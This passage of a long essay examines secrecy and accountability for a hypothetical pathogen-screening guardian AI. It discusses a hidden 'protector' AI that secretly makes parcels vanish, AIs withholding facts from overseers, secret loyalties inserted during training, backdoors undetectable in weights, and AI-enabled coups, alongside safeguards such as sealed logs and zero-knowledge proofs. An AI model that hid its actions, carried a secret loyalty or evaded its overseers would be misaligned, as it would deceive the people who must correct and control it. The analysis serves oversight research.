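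Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, thinks many of the usual objections fail, including the claim that a secret morality is a contradiction in terms. His own objection is that a moral theory can't fully justify the burdens it places on people while it is kept secret from them, because whether it is reasonable for someone to bear a burden depends partly on how that burden looks from their own position. For example, a laboratory director who loses ten days' work to a supposed courier error can't judge whether the real reason was good enough.

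A guardian would avoid one of the traditional objections to esoteric morality. Luban observed that officials who hide their principles from the public need reason to think they know better, and that the ways societies choose leaders give them little. A superintelligence would know better about viruses, but not necessarily about how much delay or surveillance people ought to accept. It would also be better than a colonial governor at keeping the perfect secrecy that Sidgwick's most extreme cases require.

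Esoteric morality also has a drawback by Sidgwick's own standards. A guardian that never broke its published rules and one that secretly broke them would publish the same promise, so people could not tell from the promise which kind they had. If people knew or suspected that the guardian's designers agreed with Sidgwick, they would have reason to doubt all its rules, even if it never made an exception.

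The council could get most of the benefit openly by publishing an exception to the hold rule. The exception could allow the guardian to keep an order for up to ten days in rare cases, require it to tell the inspectors at once, and let it wait until later to tell the customer. Laboratories would then know the worst delay to expect, and the guardian would not have to lie about the courier. Some laboratories might still make their own DNA to avoid that delay. The case for a secret exception depends on how many would do so, and on whether the guardian could keep the exception secret for decades.

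### A protector nobody knows about

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a "protector god", an almost all-powerful AI that looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists. It intervenes only in ways that let people still feel in control of their destiny. This is an extreme version of Sidgwick's idea, because the AI hides its own existence as well as its rules.

Attackers can't plan around a hidden guardian, rival states have no reason to fear it while the secret lasts, and people go on running their own institutions. But it has to let some preventable harm happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. Tegmark compares this with the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who acted on only some of the German messages they read. The pathogen guardian could not openly hold a shipment, so it would have to make parcels disappear, and do so rarely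 enough to avoid discovery.

The protector god fails nearly every version of the publicity requirement. Announcing its maxim would defeat one of the god's purposes, because people would stop feeling in control. They would also have good reason to object, since they want actual control of their future as well as the feeling of it. Thompson's second-order publicity is impossible too, because people can't know the charter of a guardian they don't know exists. Nor can the customer whose parcel vanished ever assess the reason.

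Rost adopts the political philosopher Philip Pettit's standard that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A secret protector would fail this standard even if it were perfectly kind, because people can't control a protector they don't know about.

Defenders of a hidden guardian could appeal to hypothetical consent. Thompson wrote that secret policies may be ones "to which citizens would consent if they had the opportunity", which *People's right to know and state secrecy* treats as a possible appeal to that idea. If a hidden guardian revealed after a century that it had stopped six pandemics, most people might well be glad it had existed. In Mokrosinska's terms, this might vindicate the guardian, but it would not show that the guardian had the right to act. Until the revelation, nobody else could judge whether it deserved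 vindication.

People could give actual consent without learning whether a guardian exists, by voting on whether any guardian that is ever built may hide its existence. If they agreed, its existence would no longer be a completely deep secret, because people would know there might be a guardian, and that possibility might deter some attackers. But if voters later withdrew their permission, they would not know whether there was a guardian to switch off, or whether it had obeyed.

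### Whether attackers could game a public rule

Officials and companies that use algorithms to make decisions often argue for keeping them secret because a published rule may show attackers how to get around it. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that this danger is real in fewer cases than those officials and companies suggest. It depends on how closely the signs an algorithm uses match what it is meant to detect, how easily people can change those signs, and whether the changes would lead to a wrong decision.

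The guardian might use several signs to estimate the risk of an order.

| Sign | How close it is to the real danger | How easily an attacker could change it | Whether publishing it would cause mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order contains a known dangerous sequence | Very close | With difficulty, since the attacker needs a sequence that works | Few, if the guardian hides which altered versions it recognises |
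| The laboratory has no biosafety officer | Fairly close | By hiring one | Few, if the officer is real, because the laboratory also becomes safer |
| The buyer recently bought certain machines | Not close, since many harmless laboratories buy them | By waiting a month or buying second-hand | Many |

As the second row shows, a change in behaviour isn't always gaming. If laboratories hire biosafety officers to avoid delays, the council gets what it wanted. Only the third sign clearly needs to be secret, and the council can hide it without hiding the hold rule.

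Attackers could also try to exploit the 72-hour limit. A group might place a thousand suspicious but harmless orders on the same day so that the guardian ran out of time to investigate a dangerous order placed among them. The rule already allows for this, because the guardian can take unfinished cases to the inspectors. The council would need enough inspectors to handle the extra cases, but it would not need to keep the limit secret.

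### Rules that people can read but not understand

The argument so far assumes that people can understand whatever the council publishes. Rost distinguishes two ways this can fail. Reasoning is opaque if people can't see it, and incomprehensible if they can see all of it but still can't follow it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as they received warnings about its limits. COMPAS was opaque because its maker treated it as a trade secret, but it was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the maker had published it. The guardian's estimates might be incomprehensible even if it published every step behind them.

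This is a problem for Rawls's later theory of public reason, which requires those in power to justify their most important decisions by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject a reason they can't follow. The council could require the guardian to use only reasoning that people understand, but Rost points out that it would then lose the advantage people wanted it for. The guardian might also invent simple reasons to satisfy the public. Licon cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that human experts already do this when people demand a kind of explanation that doesn't fit the experts' real judgement.

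The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. People can judge this by the authority's record, without understanding its reasoning. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy for a superintelligence, but doubts it can work when the gap in ability between the guardian and the public is very large. The guardian changes the world in which people judge it, so they can't easily tell what would have happened without it. It may also be able to influence the measures they use.

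The record is even less informative about rare disasters. If a catastrophic engineered pandemic would otherwise occur about once in fifty years, there is a 67 per cent chance of twenty years without one even if the guardian does nothing. Two quiet decades would therefore be weak evidence that it works. People could judge its ordinary decisions better, for example by checking how many of the orders it held turned out to be harmless, but the reason for having a guardian is to prevent catastrophes.

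Even if people can't follow how the guardian thinks, publicity can require rules that limit its actions in terms they understand. Under the hold rule, the guardian may impose a 72-hour delay based on an estimate that nobody can follow, because a short delay does little harm and the guardian can reverse it. To go further, it would have to show the inspectors evidence they could check themselves, such as a forged permit or a false address. A closure or an arrest would require even stronger evidence.

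This would make the guardian less effective. It would sometimes have to release an order it was right to suspect, because it couldn't explain its suspicion in a way anyone else understood.

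## What secrecy costs in accountability

The hold rule protects a laboratory only if someone can tell when the guardian breaks it and can respond. Accountability consists of three abilities: to learn what the guardian did, to judge whether it should have done it, and to impose a consequence. The consequence might be compensating the laboratory, changing the guardian, or dismissing the official who gave the order. Which of these abilities people lose depends on what the council hides.

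| Hidden item | Ability that people lose | In the case of the pathogen guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence | All three | A laboratory whose parcel disappears blames the courier |
| Its charter | Judging | The laboratory knows its order was a week late, but not that the limit was 72 hours |
| Who its principals are | Imposing a consequence | Voters don't know whose government ordered a raid |
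| Its design and weights | Judging, in part | Outsiders can't tell whether a mistaken raid was a fluke or a fault that will recur |
| Its keys and daily schedules | None, if the council publishes old schedules | Last year's sampling lists show whether the guardian neglected a town |
| Its knowledge of threats | Judging | Nobody can tell whether a virus was dangerous enough to justify closing a laboratory |
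| Its data about people | Learning, for the people concerned | A patient never finds out that the guardian read their genome |
| The record of its actions | Learning, and therefore the other two | Nobody hears about the laboratories it raided by mistake |

The keys and tomorrow's schedule are among the most useful items to an attacker, and hiding them barely reduces accountability, but hiding the record of actions reduces it nearly as much as hiding the guardian itself.

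The guardian might also do its job less well without accountability. The legal scholar Mark Chinen (2009) argues in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* that secrecy lets a government pass the harm from inaccurate intelligence on to its citizens without answering for it. If the guardian wrongly closes a laboratory and nobody finds out why, the laboratory bears the loss and the council has little reason to improve its estimates. Chinen also points out that a secret source is only as important as the effect its information has on decisions. The council could therefore be required to show inspectors that a hidden sensor had changed a decision before continuing to hide the sensor.

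### Who decides what may be secret

Suppose the council promises to hide only what would help attackers. Someone has to decide what would help them, and can't discuss that decision in public without giving the information away. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), the political theorist Rahul Sagar describes the same problem in democracies, which leave the decision to the executive. The executive runs the intelligence agencies and may be hiding its own misconduct. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

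Citizens can't solve the problem by distrusting every claim that rests on secret evidence. In 2006 the American attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, defended a warrantless wiretapping programme by saying it had helped protect the country from terrorists, but said he couldn't give examples because the programme was classified. Citizens who dismissed all such claims would be ignoring information they had allowed the government to keep secret because it mattered.

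Second-order publicity narrows the problem, but Sagar objects that even explaining a secret can reveal something, and the executive decides how much to reveal. For decades American officials resisted publishing the intelligence agencies' total budget. William Colby, a former CIA head, argued that people would ask why the figure had risen or fallen, and that the answers would soon reveal what the agencies did. The government has published the total every year since 2007 and still keeps most of the details secret, so Colby probably exaggerated the danger. But outsiders had no good way to show this while the figure was secret.

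Courts could review the executive's decisions, but in hundreds of cases over classified documents, American judges have nearly always sided with the government. They have done so even though the law lets them examine the documents and decide for themselves whether the government may withhold them. In 1985 the Supreme Court gave as a reason that judges lack the CIA director's knowledge of "the whole picture".

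Legislatures have more power than courts to investigate, but they depend on the executive for information. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned of the wiretapping from the news. Legislatures in Germany, Norway and Canada have greater access to secret intelligence, so better rules can reduce this problem.

Sagar has a deeper objection to secret committees. In an ordinary committee, one honest member who discovers wrongdoing can tell the public. A secret committee has to forbid this and decide by vote what to disclose. A majority from the governing party may help to hide the party's misconduct, while a majority from the opposition may reveal a justified secret to embarrass the government. An independent regulator would have similar discretion, and the public couldn't check how the regulator used it. Sagar concludes that secret oversight moves the danger of abuse from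 officials to their overseers.

This shows that citizens can't be sure of their overseers, but some arrangements are still much safer than others. Suppose three inspectors watch the guardian, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to cover up a scandal and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly wanting to publish something dangerous. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the inspectors decide independently.

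| Rule for publishing | Chance that the scandal stays hidden | Chance that the dangerous information gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three must agree | 22% | 0.03% |
| Any one of them may publish | 3% | 3% |

The council could combine the two rules. Any inspector could announce that the guardian had broken a particular provision of its charter, but two would have to agree before publishing the details. A lone honest inspector could then turn a deep secret into a shallow one without telling attackers much. The benefit would be smaller if the same government appointed all three inspectors, because they would probably cover up the same scandals.

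### Leaks

Sagar argues that, in practice, democracies rely on leaks. Newspapers, not courts or legislatures, exposed the wiretapping and the secret transfer of prisoners to other countries for interrogation, using information from people inside the government. The great advantage of leaks over the other remedies is that they don't depend on the good faith of the officials they expose.

Anonymous leaks also have drawbacks. Readers can't question an anonymous source, so a leaker can mislead them as easily as an official can. Before the Iraq war, Judith Miller of the *New York Times* relied on anonymous sources for influential reports about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Sagar takes some comfort from the fact that other journalists later exposed the weakness of her reporting, but they did so after the war had begun.

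A government also can't easily make leaking legal, because that would give some officials the power to publish whatever others had the power to classify. Officials could complain to an overseer instead, but they may be afraid to. When a Senate committee said it couldn't find any intelligence analysts who had felt political pressure over Iraq, Richard Kerr, a former intelligence official, said that perhaps the analysts were "wiser than to come talk to you".

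### When an AI keeps the secrets

A guardian AI would weaken all of these remedies. A judge who defers to the CIA because it knows more would have even more reason to defer to a superintelligence. The council's committees would depend on the guardian for most of what they knew about it. A guardian that worked through thousands of copies of itself would also have few uneasy employees to leak anything, since the copies would probably all have the same attitude to a secret programme.

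Some leaks would still be possible while the guardian needed people. An officer who raids a laboratory knows about the raid, and staff at a DNA company know which orders it has refused. They could expose these actions, but few of them would know the reasons. If robots carried out the raids, there would be fewer witnesses. The council therefore has a reason to keep people in some jobs that machines could do, even if the work is slower.

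The guardian may also decide for itself what to hide. In *Information Hiding*, the computer scientist Aaron Hunter (2016) imagines a machine that refuses to show a user some financial records. Most people would accept this if the machine were enforcing an access policy that a human developer gave it. Hunter is concerned with machines that enforce a policy they learned or created themselves, particularly when they hide information from the people with the highest authority to see it. For the pathogen guardian, those people are the council.

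Such secrecy might do good. Hunter retells a story, which he notes may be false, that Winston Churchill knew the Germans were about to bomb Coventry but gave no warning, to protect the codebreakers' secret. Suppose Churchill had an AI assistant that knew his mother was visiting Coventry. If he found out, he might save her and so lose the war. On a utilitarian view, the assistant should not tell him, and Hunter argues that it makes no moral difference whether the assistant is a human or a machine.

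He treats building machines that can make such decisions as a separate question, because people could use them maliciously and users would have difficulty telling. A system with an enormous database can't report everything that follows from it, so an omission may be innocent. Suppose the guardian fails to tell the council that a member state's laboratory is making a dangerous virus. The council couldn't tell whether the guardian had missed the connection, thought the evidence too weak, or was protecting that state.

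Hunter proposes that developers use formal logic to prove that a machine must be willing to share each fact it knows with some human. This would be hard to apply to a guardian whose knowledge consists of billions of learned numbers, since nobody could list the facts for the proof to cover. The condition is also too weak, because a guardian could satisfy it by telling everything to one corrupt council member. Being willing to answer questions is not enough either, because nobody knows to ask about a deep secret. Hunter distinguishes passive hiding, in which an agent doesn't volunteer information, from active hiding, in which it refuses a request. A charter that banned only active hiding would let the guardian keep its deepest secrets, so the charter would also have to list what the guardian must report without being asked, such as every raid and every change to its own software.

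In one respect, a guardian could be easier to hold to account than a human agency. It could easily record every step of its work, and cryptographic logs could make later changes to the record detectable. But a log contains only what someone put into it, and the guardian would write most of the entries.

### How secrecy helps principals take over

Even if the guardian is perfectly obedient, the council might be dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) analyses how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting this needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their work removes that check. Secrecy makes two of the routes the paper analyses easier.

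One way a small group could take control is through exclusive access to the most capable AI. The group could have it plan a coup, find weaknesses in military computers or design new weapons, while everyone who might resist has nothing comparable. The pathogen guardian would give its principals this kind of advantage. It reads hospital data and can send officers into buildings, so a few council members could have it follow their opponents and close a hostile newspaper's offices as a supposed health risk. If the council hides who gives the guardian its orders, other governments can't tell that a small group has taken control, and if it hides the record of the guardian's actions, they can't see what that group is doing.

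The other route is a secret loyalty, in which someone who helps build an AI trains it to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The AI may pass every test and act on the loyalty only when it has enough power. If it helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Goertzel considered a similar danger, a hidden override in his AI nanny, but someone must enter a password to use an override. A guardian with a secret loyalty could act for its patron without instructions, so there would be no order for an inspector to find.

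Hiding the design from everyone outside the project makes a secret loyalty easier to insert and harder to discover. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several independent bodies access to powerful capabilities, and publishing rules against using AI for coups. The council could do all this without publishing the weights, but people outside a small group would have to examine the weights and the training data, which makes theft more likely. For a guardian, that risk seems worth taking, because a thief would still have to build an organisation around the stolen copy, while whoever captured the original would already control sensors and officers all over the world.

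### Limiting what the principals can see

Some secrecy makes capture harder. A council that can read everyone's messages can blackmail people with them. If the guardian reads the messages and reports only that a particular group is making a dangerous virus, the council has much less to abuse. For example, if the guardian monitors a hundred million people and reports 200 cases a year, the council sees 200 files of evidence and nothing about anyone else. Bostrom's imagined surveillance system works partly this way, since its software can hide faces and names until investigators need them.

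The council has to set this limit openly and in advance, because a guardian that decides case by case what the council can be trusted with has begun to rule the council. A guardian that withholds raw data under a published rule is enforcing a human policy, like the more acceptable of Hunter's two machines.

A narrow report is also dangerous because a council that sees only the word "threat" can't tell whether the guardian is right. A guardian with a secret loyalty could name its patron's enemies as threats, and the council's limited view would help the guardian hide this. Inspectors would therefore need to see the evidence behind each reported case and behind a random sample of cases the guardian chose not to report.

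Principals could also get around the limit by changing what counts as a threat. If they told the guardian to report anyone who "undermines public health", it might report people who criticised the council's vaccine policy. The limit protects people only if the definition of a threat is public and the council can't change it in secret. To protect privacy, the council should therefore make more of its instructions public as well as learn less about individuals.

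### An inspector who couldn't publish the best evidence

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions.

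METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Its evidence included measurements from training, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers.

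METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted evidence was therefore a shallow secret, meaning that readers knew it existed but not what it contained.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite having access to its secrets. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

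METR still needed Anthropic's cooperation, on terms that varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under an older arrangement, Anthropic could have vetoed a review of another part of the same risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but it is little evidence of how such vetoes work in general, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

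The business committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's operations in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing the sensitivity of the information. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might be a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

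In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. He also suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version. A company that expected a subpoena after every voluntary inspection might stop inviting inspectors, so subpoenas would work better if the law required every company to undergo inspections.

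The arrangement divided the three abilities between different bodies. METR could learn and judge, but the only consequence it could impose was publishing its opinion. Parliament can make laws, but it couldn't see the evidence it wanted to judge. A guardian's inspectors would need a legal right of access that the council couldn't withdraw. They would also need the power to suspend some of the guardian's activities, or to bring their evidence to a body with that power. The guardian would have one fewer reason for redactions, since it would have no commercial rivals and so no trade secrets to protect.

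### A dispute that outsiders can't settle

Inspectors also need insiders who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

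The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Either account could be true. An organisation that shares secrets with inspectors needs rules about how its staff do so, and someone with good motives can still break them. But a company could also use such rules to punish people for telling inspectors something inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the policies allowed, and some of that may be confidential. Sagar's problem arises here inside a company, because OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated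 the breach and chose the penalty.

Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an inspector now have a reason to say less. A guardian's charter could reduce this uncertainty by letting staff report anything to the inspectors through a protected channel, without asking permission. Someone outside the council would have to decide whether a person had misused it. The channel would make leaks somewhat more likely, and a spy on the staff could exploit it if an inspector worked for an attacker.

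### Publishing the record later

The council could also publish its secrets after a limited time. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that publishing a secret eventually stops being harmful, but the public always needs to be able to judge its rulers. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi calls reviewing secret decisions afterwards retrospective oversight. It relies on freedom of information laws, a legislature with the power to investigate, and a free press. He argues that citizens are more willing to support a secret policy if they know it can be examined later, and that this support makes the state stronger.

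Colaresi found that democracies with stronger retrospective oversight tended to do better in international disputes than those with weaker oversight. This counts against the view that a state must choose between accountability and security. It is weaker evidence that oversight caused the success, because capable governments may be good at both oversight and handling disputes. The evidence also comes only from states, which depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. A guardian that needed little from citizens would gain less from their support.

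Delayed disclosure works only if someone keeps the records and someone is later willing to release them. Sagar recalls that American officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. In 2001, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Reagan's papers were likely to discuss Bush's father, who had been Reagan's vice-president. A new government may also release only what embarrasses its predecessor. The council could avoid some of these problems by making publication automatic after a fixed period, as the charter does for held orders, but that would not suit records about a virus that was still dangerous when the period ended.

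The threat of later disclosure deters misconduct only if those responsible expect to face the consequences. Suppose an official would gain 10 units from misusing the guardian and lose 50 if the public found out. If the chance of disclosure is 90 per cent, the expected loss is 45, which is enough to deter the official. But if the misuse gave the official enough power to cut that chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss would be only 5, and the official would gain by going ahead. Delayed disclosure therefore works well against petty abuse but badly against a coup, because the leaders of a successful coup would control the archives.

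Delayed disclosure fails completely if the harm is irreversible. Sagar quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that democracies learn from experience, but that many peoples "cannot await the results of their errors without perishing". If the guardian released a modified virus to spread immunity and the virus mutated into a deadly one, publishing the decision ten years later would not help the people who had died.

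The council could instead time each review according to how easily the action could be undone. The guardian could still hold a parcel and explain why afterwards, but it would need inspectors to see the evidence and agree before it destroyed a laboratory's only samples or released anything into the environment. In an emergency it might have to act before the inspectors could meet, and the charter could then limit it to reversible steps, such as sealing the laboratory. Sometimes those steps wouldn't be enough to stop an outbreak, so the council would have to decide beforehand whether to accept that risk or let the guardian take irreversible steps that nobody else had checked.

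## Checking a guardian without seeing its secrets

People can check what a guardian did without learning everything it knows. Openness means people can read information about the guardian. Verifiability means outsiders can confirm a claim about it without trusting whoever makes the claim. The council could provide either without the other.

| | Outsiders can check the claim | Outsiders can't check the claim |
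|---|---|---|
| **Published information** | The guardian released a held order within 72 hours | The published weights contain no secret loyalty |
| **Hidden information** | Nobody has altered the sealed record of last month's raids | The guardian stopped an attack last year, but the evidence is classified |

Even publishing the guardian's weights wouldn't show whether it secretly served one council member. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains the model can plant behaviour that nobody could feasibly find by studying its weights. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been developing ways to check claims about hidden information.

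### Sealing a record now and opening it later

A log of the guardian's actions is good evidence only if nobody can rewrite it after a scandal. The council can prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a record now and lets people read it later, like a sealed envelope left in public view. A sealed log of the pathogen guardian's raids would work as follows:

1. The guardian writes an entry, such as "searched laboratory 88 on 3 May", and attaches a long random number.
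2. It puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text, or find a different text with the same code.
3. It joins this code to the one it published for the previous entry, hashes the pair and publishes the result.
4. When the period of secrecy ends, it releases the entry and the random number. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published code.

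The random number prevents guessing. With 5,000 laboratories and 365 dates, there are only about 1.8 million possible entries, so without the random number an attacker could hash them all and find the match.

Each code depends on all the earlier ones, so changing the entry for 3 May would change every code published since. Gopalakrishna (2026) built an audit log of this kind for AI systems that pass work to each other, in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) describes a ledger in which both parties to an interaction also sign the record, which makes it harder for either to shift blame later.

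The laboratories that the guardian searches can also help reveal missing entries. If the guardian had to give each one a signed receipt, a receipt with no matching entry would prove that it had left out a raid. The guardian might also refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost the random number. To protect against this, the council could have the guardian split the number among several inspectors, as SecureDNA does with its key.

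Anyone who sees a sealed log can still count its entries. If it usually gained four a day and suddenly gained forty, attackers would know that something had alarmed the guardian. To hide such jumps, the guardian could publish exactly fifty codes every day and use blank entries to make up the number, since nobody can tell a blank from a real entry until someone opens it.

Inspectors could open a random sample of entries before the secrecy period ends. Suppose 50 of 10,000 entries record breaches of the charter. Inspectors who open 300 have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, and if they open 1,000 the chance is over 99 per cent. But if only one entry records a breach, inspectors who open 300 have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a good way to check the guardian's routine work, but it would probably miss a single catastrophic act, so inspectors should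 read every entry about a raid.

### Proving that two warheads match

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the statement is false, the prover will almost always fail. One of the easiest examples to follow uses neutrons instead of mathematics.

Suppose a country has promised to dismantle some nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that it is handing over real warheads and not replicas, but they mustn't learn how the warheads are designed. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* in 2014. Here it is with invented numbers, for a single point on the detector:

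1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is real, such as one taken from a missile picked at random.
2. Both sides agree that every detector should finish with a count of 1,000.
3. A real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at this point. The country secretly loads two detectors with a count of 700 each, which is like a photographic negative of the warhead.
4. The inspectors choose at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are testing.
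5. A neutron beam passes through both objects, and the inspectors read the totals.

Suppose the object is a replica that lets 450 neutrons through.

| Count loaded in advance | Total behind the real warhead | Total behind the replica |
|---|---|---|
| 700, as agreed | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 550, to suit the replica | 850 | 1,000 |

A genuine total of 1,000 would typically vary by about 32 through chance, so 1,150 stands out. The country's best way to cheat is to load one detector with 700 and the other with 550, and hope that the inspectors put the one loaded with 550 behind the replica, which they will do half the time. If the inspectors repeat the test ten times with newly loaded detectors, the country has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing every time.

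If the country is honest, every detector shows about 1,000. The inspectors knew that beforehand, so they learn nothing about the design from the readings. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes a version with photographic film, in which the image of a real warhead falls on its own negative and leaves a uniform grey.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a working experiment that used pieces of metal instead of warheads. Its detectors contained no electronics, since electronics could have hidden a way to cheat or leak the measurements. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a software prototype that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads under a treaty without revealing sensitive operational details.

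The method works only if the reference is genuine. If the inspectors started with a replica, the test would correctly show that every other replica matched it. For the pathogen guardian, the reference could be a version of the software that inspectors had examined closely. The council would then have to prove that it was still running that version.

### Surveillance orders that stay sealed

The guardian's work involves other organisations, whose records can be checked against each other. Secret surveillance in America also involves several organisations. Judges approve orders that let investigators get people's emails and phone records from companies. They seal the orders so that suspects won't destroy evidence, and often forbid the companies to tell their customers. The public therefore can't easily tell how much surveillance there is or whether investigators stay within the orders.

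In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a system that keeps court orders secret while making them easier to check. A judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger. Investigators post a commitment to the request they send to a company, and the company posts one to its response. Each also posts a zero-knowledge proof that its step is consistent with the others. The public learns that a request is based on a judge's order, but not who the suspect is.

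The pathogen guardian could use the same arrangement to hold an order for longer than 72 hours. The inspectors would act as the judge, the guardian as the investigators, and the DNA manufacturer as the company. If the inspectors hadn't approved a hold, the guardian couldn't produce a valid proof, and the manufacturer would know to refuse the request.

Frankle and colleagues also wanted the public to see totals without any court revealing its own figures. They used secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result while keeping their inputs private. Suppose three regional offices of the guardian have held 12, 7 and 30 orders. Each office splits its number into three random parts and sends one part to each office, including itself.

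| | Part sent to office A | Part sent to office B | Part sent to office C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 45 | −60 | 27 | 12 |
| Office B | −20 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Office C | 8 | 31 | −9 | 30 |
| **Published subtotal** | **33** | **−14** | **30** | **49** |

Each office publishes only the sum of the parts it received. The three subtotals add up to 49, the true total, but no office has seen another's number. Real systems choose the parts so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to have any value. Frankle and colleagues showed that their methods were fast enough for the whole federal court system.

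Their system can't detect a case that the judge, the investigators and the company all agree to leave off the ledger. A guardian with its own sensors and robots could leave a case off by itself, because no other organisation would have a record of what it did. The council could prevent some of this by requiring the guardian to act through other organisations where it can, for example by asking a manufacturer to stop a parcel instead of intercepting it itself.

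### Proving which AI gave an answer

A proof of inference would let people outside the project check that the guardian estimated at least a 1 per cent risk before it held an order. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. The council would publish a commitment to the guardian's weights. The proof would then show that those weights produced a particular estimate for a particular order, and both the weights and the order could stay secret.

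Checking a large model without seeing its secrets was impractical until recently. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system that lets an AI company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg (2026), who describes a rival system in *Sable*, writes that FlashProve has handled a model with about 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

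One difficulty is that ordinary AI arithmetic isn't exact, so the same model can give slightly different results depending on how the computer groups and orders its sums. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the company has to run that version for the proof to apply. The replacement is less accurate. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model had the same most likely next token, or piece of text, as the original 86.3 per cent of the time.

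Two other systems save work by checking only samples. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the model's ordinary arithmetic and checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further by committing to every intermediate value and then revealing only those along a few random paths from the answer back to the input.

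| System | What a proof covers | Reported cost | Main weakness for a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, one token of the answer | 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Does not check answers chosen partly at random |
| Sable | Every token of the answer | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model | About 19,000 proofs would reveal secret weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Random samples of the calculation | 450 seconds for a very small model | At its default settings, almost half of the work or the tokens could be wrong |
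| Anchuri and colleagues' system | A few random paths | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full proof by an older method | Reveals some of the weights, and has a weaker guarantee |

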